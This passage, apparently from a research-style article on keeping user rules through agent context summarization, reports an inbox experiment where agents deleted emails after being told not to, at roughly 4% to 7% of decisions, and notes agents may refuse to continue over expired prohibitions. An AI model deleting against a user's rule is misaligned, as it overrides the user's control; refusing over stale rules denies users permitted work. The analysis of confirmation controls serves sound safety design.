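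The extractor can also miss stated caveats, because its prompt excludes background facts that don't imply a rule about the assistant's behaviour. It would probably save "Never email a customer without approval" but not "These sales figures are provisional" or "The backup server is not encrypted". These methods were built to protect instructions, but much restrictive content consists of facts.

Rules can also expire, as "Don't act until I tell you to" does once the user tells the agent to act. The list Wang and colleagues describe only grows, because it has no step for removing instructions. If the user approves deletions and the next summary leaves out the approval, the agent will see a prohibition that no longer applies and may refuse to continue. Refusing is usually the safer mistake, but users who encounter it often may turn the protection off.

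Trukhina and Vashkelis would have the software mark outdated decisions and detect conflicts. They define two commitments as conflicting if they have the same type, subject, property and scope but incompatible values. This definition could miss ordinary changes of mind. If the software records "no external libraries" as a constraint and a later "let's use pandas after all" as a decision, the two don't count as a conflict because their types differ. Exceptions pose a similar problem. "Never email customers" and "email the customer about order 14" have different scopes, so both would remain, and the agent would have to work out that the second is an exception to the first.

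### A kept rule can still be broken

A model can break a rule even when the rule has been perfectly preserved. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted emails after the user had restated the rule. With the extractor's list attached, models chose the forbidden answer about 4% to 7% of the time. If an agent complied with a rule 96% of the time and each decision were independent, it would make ten decisions without a violation about two times in three.

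Some rules don't need to depend on the model's memory. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool worked without separate approval. If it had required the user's confirmation, the agent could not have deleted anything in those sessions, whatever the summary contained. This kind of control suits actions that software can recognize, such as deleting a file, spending money or emailing an outside address. A control that detects when a report presents a provisional figure as final is much harder to build.
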